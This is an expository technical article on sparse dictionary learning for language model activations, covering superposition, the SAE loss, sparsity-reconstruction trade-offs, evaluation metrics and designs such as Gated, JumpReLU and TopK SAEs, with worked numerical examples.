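# Sparsity, interpretability and capacity in dictionary learning for language model activations

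## Sparse dictionaries and what is traded off

Sparse dictionary learning methods represent data as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Researchers who study the internals of language models apply these methods to activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each token (a word or a piece of one) at a given layer. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained separately from the language model, and hope that each direction in its dictionary will stand for one concept that a person can understand. Using fewer directions per token should make the result easier to read, but it also leaves more of the activation unexplained, so anyone who trains an SAE has to balance readability against accuracy.

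### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading an activation one neuron, or coordinate, at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A reader learns very little from knowing that such a neuron is active.

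The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed it in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature, meaning a concept that the model itself represents, as a direction in the space of activations. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A space of $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A model that uses nearly perpendicular directions can therefore store far more than $n$ features, but the features interfere with each other. When one is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

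Interference does little harm if features are rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

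*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example. Two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each take the value 0 or 1 and share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ indicates that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ indicates the second. This method fails only when both features are present, because $h$ is then 0 and both seem absent. If each feature appears independently with probability $p = 0.01$, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. The method requires a nonlinear step to treat positive and negative values separately. A linear readout of $h$ captures at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

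Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove that a language model uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions and both are rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both features even though the features remain perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues consider a neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the lowest achievable prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the lowest loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even when there is no superposition. This makes the case for trying a dictionary somewhat stronger than the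 case for the superposition hypothesis that inspired it.

### The dictionary and its loss

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE has to learn a dictionary of these directions, although neither the directions nor their number is given in advance.

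Sparsity makes it conceivable to recover a long list of feature values from a shorter list of numbers, which would otherwise seem impossible. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single text contains very few. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

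An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latent values $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ has $n$ entries, the dimension of the model's activations, and $z$ has $m$ entries, one per latent, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ (of size $m \times n$) and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ (of length $m$) determine what each latent responds to. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ (of size $n \times m$) is the dictionary, and its column $d_i$ is the direction for latent $i$. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ (of length $n$) is a fixed offset. The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$,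 and only the latents with nonzero $z_i$ contribute to it.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. $S(z)$ is the sparsity penalty, which grows as the code becomes less sparse, and $\lambda$ is its strength. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparsity more weight relative to reconstruction error. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives this general form with an optional further term, which some designs use to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. Many designs also fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1. Without some such rule, training could shrink the values in $z$ and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower a penalty on the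 size of $z$ without changing the reconstruction. TopK methods drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latent values.

This loss has no term for concepts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the objective covers reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate goal. Whether optimizing the objective also recovers that structure, and at what sparsity, is an empirical question.

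### Width and L0

A dictionary's capacity, meaning how much of an activation it can represent, depends on its width and its L0. Width is the total number of latents, $m$, and L0 is the average number of latents with nonzero values per token. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time, its reconstruction (ignoring the offset) must lie along one of the $m$ dictionary directions. With two active latents, it can lie anywhere in the region between a pair of directions. Increasing the width adds more of these regions, while increasing L0 gives each region more dimensions.

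An SAE can have far more latents than are active on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which is under 0.03% of the latents even in the smallest dictionary. The total number of latents can also overstate an SAE's usable capacity, since 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

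Researchers choose the dictionary's width, which is not an estimate of how many features the model has. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares width to a "knob" for resolution, because a larger dictionary gives a finer view of the model.

A small example shows what each kind of capacity does. Take three perpendicular directions of length 1, call them $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and suppose an activation is

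$$x = 2d_1 + 1d_2 + 0.3d_3$$

Its squared length is $4 + 1 + 0.09 = 5.09$. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these directions and the offset is zero. Because the directions are perpendicular, dropping one adds the square of its coefficient to the error and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so it is best to drop the smallest coefficient first.

| Latents kept | Squared error | Share of 5.09 left out |
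|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1.09 | 21.4% |

Going from three latents to two adds almost no reconstruction error, while going from two to one adds more than eleven times as much. If each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to this error, keeping a direction lowers the total exactly when its squared coefficient is larger than $\lambda$. The code with the lowest total keeps all three directions at $\lambda = 0.05$, two at $\lambda = 0.5$, and only $d_1$ at $\lambda = 2$. The direction with the smallest coefficient is dropped first, but it may not be the one that matters least to a person reading the code or to the model's next prediction.

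Adding width can also reduce the error while L0 stays at one. If the dictionary gains a fourth direction, along $2d_1 + d_2$, a single latent with this direction reconstructs everything except $0.3d_3$, and the error falls from 1.09 to 0.09, the same as with two latents before. But if $d_1$ and $d_2$ stood for two separate concepts, the new latent stands for a particular blend of them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which an SAE of infinite width could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still offer no meaningful insight into the model. Such an SAE would be a lookup table with a separate entry for every activation.

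### How researchers score a dictionary

Explained variance restates the reconstruction error on a common scale:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over activations, and $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is their total variance, the average squared distance from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance. The standard picture of the trade-off is the sparsity-reconstruction curve, which plots reconstruction error against L0 for dictionaries trained at different settings.

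An error of a given size can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the later layers do with the part that went missing. Loss recovered addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the running model in place of the original activation. In the notation of Karvonen and colleagues it is

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary loss at predicting the next token, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero. Suppose these are 3.00, 3.35 and 10.00. The score is then 0.95, which sounds excellent largely because a model with a zeroed activation is so bad. Some researchers use the average activation as the reference instead of zero, and as Shi and colleagues warn, scores with different references are not comparable.

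Neither of these measures captures how well a person can understand a latent, which the automated interpretability score is meant to estimate. One language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire on other texts, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses the correlation between the two. On this scale, a latent described as the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one described as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how often the predicting model correctly predicts whether a text activates the latent. A correlation of 0.55 is quite different from an accuracy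 of 0.55, which is close to guessing if half the texts activate the latent, so comparing scores across papers requires knowing how each was calculated.

Sparse probing starts with a concept that people have already labelled, such as positive sentiment in product reviews. The researcher finds the few latents whose average values differ most between examples with and without the concept, trains a linear classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the dictionary has isolated the concept. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) runs the test with 1 to 32 latents on 36 classification tasks, and again on a broader set of 113 datasets. Papers often write the number of probed latents as $k$, which is unrelated to the $k$ of TopK methods.

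### Why the answer has to be known in advance

All of these measures are indirect. A latent may have a clear description, or predict a label well, without matching anything the model represents. Comparing the dictionary with the model's true features would be a direct check, but nobody has a list of those features. For this reason, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the usual measures proxies, and lists agreement with known features, where these exist, among the properties a good proxy should have.

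With synthetic data, the researcher knows the true features. The researcher fixes a set of feature directions, decides how often each feature occurs and which ones tend to occur together, and then generates activations by adding up the active directions. The SAE trains only on these sums. The researcher can then compare each $d_i$ with the true directions, and each latent's firing with the firing of the feature it resembles. The researcher also knows the exact true L0, which is the average number of features active per input. In one small set-up in *Sparse but Wrong*, five features are each present with probability 0.4, so the true L0 is 2. The SynthSAEBench data are closer to realistic scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time.

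This approach is limited because features in synthetic data are directions by construction, while real activations may be messier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. A method that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will. The benchmark cannot test automated interpretability scores, because artificial features come with no text to describe.

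Researchers have drawn four different conclusions about the trade-off. Some consider any reasonably low L0 as valid as another, and judge a method better if it has less error at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, set by how many features are really active, and that an SAE trained at a different L0 learns wrong directions. Others hold that sparsity is the wrong objective at any setting, because it favours codes that distort concepts in order to activate fewer latents. A fourth group holds that the best sparsity depends on the use, so a dictionary for finding concepts may call for a different setting from one for preserving the model's behaviour.

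## How penalties and activation rules set the sparsity level

A trainer can control a dictionary's L0 through a penalty in the loss or a rule in the encoder. A rule such as TopK lets the trainer set the number of active latents directly, whereas with a penalty the trainer chooses $\lambda$ and finds out the number afterwards. The most common penalty also makes the values of the active latents too small, and several later designs exist mainly to correct this.

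### What an L1 penalty does to one latent

Early SAEs for language models used the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values, $S(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$. A count of the active latents would be a simpler penalty, but it is awkward to train with because gradient descent lowers the loss through slight changes to the parameters, which almost never alter the count.

Take the earlier example of three perpendicular directions of length 1 with coefficients 2, 1 and 0.3. Because the directions are perpendicular, the loss splits into a separate piece for each latent. If $a$ is the true coefficient and $z$ is the latent's value, that piece is

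$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

For positive $z$ its slope is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, that point is negative and the loss rises as soon as $z$ leaves zero, so the best value is zero. For any positive $a$, then,

$$z = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2)$$

The penalty removes every latent whose coefficient is below $\lambda/2$ and subtracts $\lambda/2$ from all the others.

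| $\lambda$ | Latent values | L0 | Squared error | Error if the survivors kept their full values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 3.34 | 1.09 |

L0 falls and the error rises as $\lambda$ grows, but the dropped latents account for only part of the error. At $\lambda = 1$, dropping the smallest coefficient adds 0.09 to the error. The other 0.50 comes from the two remaining latents, whose coefficients are each 0.5 too low. This underestimation is called shrinkage, and it makes the reconstruction worse without making the code sparser.

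*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) measures shrinkage with a number $\gamma$, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ minimizes the squared error. A value of 1 means no shrinkage, and lower values mean more shrinkage. In the example at $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma$ is about 0.71. Dividing by it turns the values 1.5 and 0.5 into 2.1 and 0.7 and cuts the error from 0.59 to 0.19. This is still about twice the 0.09 that the two latents could achieve, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from each latent and a single multiplier can't restore both values.

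### Why λ has no fixed meaning

The threshold $\lambda/2$ is in the same units as the activations. If a model's activations were twice as large, the coefficients in the example would be 4, 2 and 0.6, and $\lambda = 1$ would keep all three latents instead of two. The trainer would have to double $\lambda$ to get the original code back at the new scale. A penalty on the number of active latents keeps a latent when its squared coefficient exceeds $\lambda$, so the trainer would have to quadruple $\lambda$ in that case.

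Papers also scale the squared error in the loss differently. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) puts a factor of ½ in front of it, which moves the threshold from $\lambda/2$ to $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide it by the number of dimensions, and for their standard L1 SAEs on the larger models they divide it again by the average length of an activation. The values of $\lambda$ for the two designs in their paper are therefore not comparable with each other or with those in other papers.

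The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the lengths of the dictionary directions, so many designs fix these lengths at 1. An alternative is to weight each latent in the penalty by the length of its direction, giving $\sum_i z_i \|d_i\|_2$. Training cannot lower this penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Even with these conventions fixed, the same $\lambda$ gives different L0 values at different layers of one model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs of their new design on the residual stream (the running total of layer outputs) of Google's Gemma-7B. With $\lambda = 0.001$, L0 was 3.0 at layer 6, 8.2 at layer 20 and 54.4 at layer 27. The optimiser's settings also affect L0. Two of their L1 SAEs at layer 13 had the same $\lambda$ and width, but L0 was 44.8 with a learning rate of 0.001 and 80.8 with a learning rate of 0.00075.

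Their results include a sweep of $\lambda$ for L1 SAEs on the attention outputs at layer 20, with the number of latents (196,608) and the learning rate held fixed.

| $\lambda$ | L0 | Loss recovered | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 69.0% | 0.715 |
| 0.00007 | 15.9 | 75.8% | 0.755 |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 83.0% | 0.786 |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 89.5% | 0.841 |
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 92.5% | 0.878 |
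| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 96.6% | 0.895 |

Cutting $\lambda$ to a ninth of its highest value multiplied L0 by about thirty. The last halving alone more than tripled L0 and raised loss recovered by four percentage points. Shrinkage was worst at the sparsest settings, as the formula predicts. The effects on loss at this site are small in absolute terms, since setting these attention outputs to zero raises the model's prediction loss by only 0.03. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, ran a similar sweep on GPT-2 small and also found that a higher $\lambda$ gave a lower L0 and a larger squared reconstruction error.

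Trainers who want a particular L0 usually train several SAEs at different values of $\lambda$, then try a value between the two whose results bracket the target. For an L0 of 64 at the site in the table, $\lambda$ must lie between 0.00002 and 0.00003. Drawing a straight line between those two points on logarithmic scales gives an estimate of about 0.000026, which another training run would have to confirm. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Chaudhry and colleagues tuned only the main penalty strength of their method. Aiming for L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, they reached 34.5, 68.8 and 125.8.

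The search over $\lambda$ can fail when training is unstable. At layer 6 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, three L1 SAEs with $\lambda$ at 0.00003, 0.00002 and 0.00001 had L0 values of 18.1, 10.5 and 19.0. The second run should have been denser than the first because its penalty was smaller. In all three, more than 80% of the latents never fired, so $\lambda$ was not the only thing determining how many were active.

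### Separating detection from magnitude

An L1 SAE's encoder has two jobs: deciding which latents are active, and estimating how large their values should be. Only the first job needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore give each job its own calculation in the Gated SAE:

$$z = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

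The first factor, the gate, is 1 for each latent that should be active and 0 for the rest. The second factor is the magnitude, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The two matrices share the same row directions and differ only in the scale of each row, which saves parameters. If the gate sets the coefficient 0.3 to zero in the running example, the other magnitudes can stay at 2 and 1, and the error is 0.09.

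The gate's output jumps from 0 to 1, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 penalty therefore applies to the positive part of the numbers inside the gate, before the jump. A penalty alone would push all of these numbers down, so a third term in the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation from the same numbers through a frozen copy of the dictionary. This extra reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by about 50%.

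The design does remove shrinkage, since $\gamma$ stayed between 0.99 and 1.04 for Gated SAEs at the site in the sweep above. But Gated SAEs also learn better directions. In a one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took trained L1 SAEs, froze their directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs, so most of the improvement must have come from better directions in the encoder and the dictionary. Gated SAEs also got worse when the third loss term could alter the dictionary, which fits the idea that an L1 penalty worsens any parameters it helps train.

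The level of sparsity in training also affects the dictionary. In another test, the researchers discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to pick latents from each trained dictionary. When the search could use only about 10 latents, dictionaries from SAEs with an L0 near 100 often gave better reconstructions than dictionaries from SAEs with an L0 near 10. The researchers caution that L1 SAEs have many latents with tiny values, which inflate L0, so the mismatch between the training L0 and the number of latents used in the search may be smaller than it looks.

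JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, replace the gate with one learned threshold $\theta_i$ per latent. If $u_i$ is the encoder's raw output for latent $i$, then

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A toy case from the Gated SAE paper shows why the threshold is useful. Suppose a latent's raw output has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when its feature is absent, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. The noise comes from other features whose directions overlap with this one. A plain ReLU fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Lowering the encoder's offset by 1 reduces these false activations to about 16%, but it also turns a true value of 2 into 1. Doubling the output corrects the 2 but turns 2.5 into 3 and 1.5 into 1. A JumpReLU with a threshold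 of 1 has the same false activation rate and leaves every value above the threshold unchanged.

The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $z$. For a single activation, a tiny change in a threshold usually makes no difference to this loss. Averaged over many activations it does, because a few raw outputs always lie close to the threshold. The slope of the average loss is

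$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, u_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the raw outputs at the threshold. The expectation is the error added by switching off a latent whose raw output is at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the penalty this removes. Training raises the threshold when $\lambda$ is larger than the added error and lowers it when $\lambda$ is smaller. If the directions are perpendicular, the added error is $\theta_i^2$, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the threshold is about 0.71, so the coefficients 2 and 1 pass through unchanged.

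Since almost no raw output falls exactly on a threshold, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from outputs within a narrow window around it. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The penalty changes only the thresholds, so the encoder matrix and the dictionary are trained on reconstruction error alone. Because the penalty counts active latents, it stays the same when latents shrink and dictionary directions lengthen, so it does not itself require directions of fixed length. Researchers still have to search for the $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0.

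A related method, P-annealing, keeps a smooth penalty, $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|^p$, but lowers $p$ from 1 towards 0 during training, so the penalty starts as L1 and gradually approaches a count of the nonzero $z_i$.

### Fixing the number of active latents

TopK methods make the search for $\lambda$ unnecessary. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the rule for images, a decade before researchers applied it widely to language models. The encoder calculates its raw outputs, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero:

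$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}},\; k\big)$$

Training then minimises reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the values that remain. With $k = 2$, the running example keeps the values 2 and 1 and has an error of 0.09.

Picking the largest raw outputs is only a good rule if they belong to the right latents. Makhzani and Frey prove a condition that guarantees this when an activation is an exact sum of $k$ dictionary directions of length 1. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap (the absolute inner product) between any two directions in the dictionary, and let $z_1$ and $z_k$ be the largest and smallest of the true coefficients. The $k$ largest raw outputs belong to the correct latents if

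$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}$$

For coefficients of 2 and 1, the condition allows an overlap of up to 0.125. If 32 latents are active and the largest coefficient is still twice the smallest, it allows less than 0.008. The TopK dictionaries that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Pythia 70M, a small open language model, contained pairs of directions with an overlap of about 0.99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so TopK may still select the right latents in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at the sizes people use.

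The choice of $k$ also changes which features the dictionary contains. On handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey found very local features at $k = 100$ and longer pen strokes at $k = 40$, where fewer units were available for each image and each unit had to cover more of it.

A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of latents, whether its activation is simple or complicated. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $N \times k$ largest values across a batch of $N$ activations. Suppose $k = 2$ and the batch holds two activations, one with coefficients 2, 1 and 0.3 and the other with 3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps two from each, which leaves a total squared error of 0.10. BatchTopK keeps three from the first and one from the second, which leaves 0.05. The average number of latents per token is still $k$, but the code for one token depends on which other tokens are in its batch.

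Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, set the number from an estimate of how complex the text is. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at a text's last token. The predicted score $c$ determines the number of latents:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - 0.5\right)}}$$

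The constant $s$ controls how sharply $k$ rises with complexity. With the paper's limits of 20 and 320 on $k$, a text halfway up the complexity scale gets 170 latents. The SAE first trains with the probe frozen, and then the two train together.

AdaptiveK is based on the assumption that a text which reads as more complex has more features active at its last token, but the ratings measure only how complex the text reads. On Pythia 70M, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.72, so the allocation of latents is also fairly noisy. Yao and colleagues say that their method removes the need to train a separate SAE for each sparsity level, but someone still has to choose the minimum and maximum number of active latents. They also report an example with 394 active latents, which exceeds the formula's maximum of 320. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs already use more latents on some tokens than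 on others, because their penalties constrain only the average number.

### Latents that stop firing

All of these methods can leave some latents permanently inactive, or dead. In an SAE with a ReLU, a latent whose raw output is negative on every input gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays inactive. TopK produces dead latents through its selection step. Makhzani and Frey observed that when $k$ is small, a few units are selected early in training, improve as a result, and keep being selected, while the others never change. They addressed this by starting with $k = 100$ and lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

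Trainers of language model SAEs more often give dead latents new weights or add an auxiliary loss. In Minegishi and colleagues' version, a latent typically counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. The auxiliary loss trains a group of dead latents, usually 512, to reconstruct what the active latents miss. It adds about 10% to training compute. Without this loss, the number of dead latents in their GPT-2 SAEs rose substantially.

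Chaudhry and colleagues call the problem feature starvation and trace it to dictionaries whose directions overlap heavily. If two directions are nearly the same, a tiny change in the activation can move the best L1 code from one latent to the other. An SAE's encoder, a single linear step followed by a ReLU, cannot reproduce such sudden switches. They argue that training instead pushes the unstable latents below zero, where they stay.

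Their alternative, the adaptive elastic net, minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2 \|z\|_2^2$$

The squared term makes the best code change smoothly with the activation. It also favours spreading values across latents. For example, if two latents have identical directions, the L1 term is the same whether one has the value $a$ or both have $a/2$, but the squared term is half as large when both have $a/2$. The weight $w_i$ depends on how a latent's average value compares with the average among the top 5% of latents. It is 1 for a latent at that level, lower for stronger ones, and as high as 10 for weak ones. A warm-up period with equal weights keeps latents that are slow to become active from dying immediately.

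The study measured shrinkage and dead latents on Pythia 70M, with 4,096 latents, and on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072. On Pythia, the plain L1 penalty lost up to about 25% of the activations' magnitude at an L0 near 22. The study's ratio compares the total size of the reconstruction with that of the original, so it also falls when latents are missing, and not all of this loss is shrinkage in the sense derived above. TopK has no penalty that would cause shrinkage, but it still lost about 5% at an L0 of 128. The adaptive elastic net lost about 12% at the same L0, even though its weights are supposed to eliminate shrinkage.

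| Model and target L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
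| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The new penalty left fewer dead latents than TopK in five of the six comparisons, the exception being the sparsest setting on Pythia. But Chaudhry and colleagues ran TopK without its usual auxiliary loss, to keep compute equal and test each method on its own. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the TopK figures weak evidence about the dictionaries people actually train. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute it to the weights, which they say penalise the most active latents more strongly, but the formula penalises those latents least. The squared term, which favours sharing, may be a better explanation.

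Some latents may be dead on Llama because the concepts they would represent are rare in the training data, which covered only about 400 million tokens. Rarity cannot explain the dead latents on the study's synthetic data, where each of the 1,024 features is present in about 1.6% of inputs. When feature directions overlapped heavily and L0 was near 16, 97.7% of TopK's latents were dead, compared with 40.9% for the adaptive elastic net. The adaptive elastic net also explained slightly more variance in that setting.

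On the real models, the variance results are reversed. At an L0 near 32 on Llama, TopK explained half of the variance with roughly 15,700 live latents, while the adaptive elastic net explained a fifth with about 58,500 live latents.

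## The view that sparsity is a free choice

Most papers that introduced new SAE designs in 2023 and 2024 treated L0 as the user's choice. On this view, any reasonably low L0 is legitimate, and one method improves on another if it reconstructs activations better at the same L0.

### Why the user might be free to choose

The activations don't determine how much accuracy a person should give up for a shorter code. Someone who reads codes by hand may reasonably accept a large error to get 20 latents per token instead of 100, while someone who puts the reconstruction back into the model may reasonably prefer 100 latents and a smaller error.

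This argument doesn't require the dictionary to match the model's own features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write in the Gated SAE paper that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition should be useful in its own right, even if the model also represents things in ways an SAE cannot capture. If usefulness is the standard, two dictionaries with different L0 values can both meet it.

Treating L0 as free also lets researchers compare methods without agreeing on the best L0. If method B has less error than method A at every L0, then B is better whatever L0 a user prefers. Researchers call this a Pareto improvement. They have to say which part of the range matters only if the two methods' curves of error against L0 cross. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach, so the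 comparison also has to account for width.

The view is limited to a *reasonable* L0 because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions. Any activation with $n$ entries can be rebuilt from $n$ independent directions. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues count dictionaries with an L0 below 100 as reasonably sparse.

Not everyone who worked this way thought usefulness was the only standard. The Gated SAE paper also expresses the hope that the learned directions will match those the model uses. If only some values of L0 produce such a dictionary, the choice is free only among those values.

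### A smooth curve without a knee

The main early evidence for the view comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who trained L1 SAEs at many values of the penalty strength $\lambda$ and plotted the unexplained variance against L0. The curve was consistently smooth, with no "bump" or "knee" where extra latents suddenly stopped helping. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into a sparse code, but added that confirming it would take many more experiments.

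We would expect a knee in the error curve if every activation were the sum of a fixed number of equally strong features. Suppose an activation has four perpendicular features, each with a coefficient of 1, and the dictionary contains exactly their directions. The squared error then falls by 1 with each latent until it reaches zero at four. If the coefficients are instead 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, each added latent reduces the error by less than the one before.

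| Latents kept | Squared error, equal coefficients | Squared error, unequal coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The second curve flattens gradually and has no corner at four, although exactly four features are present. Averaging over tokens with different numbers of features would smooth it further, as would the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. A smooth curve would appear if no L0 were correct, but it could also appear if a correct L0 existed, so the caution in the original paper was justified.

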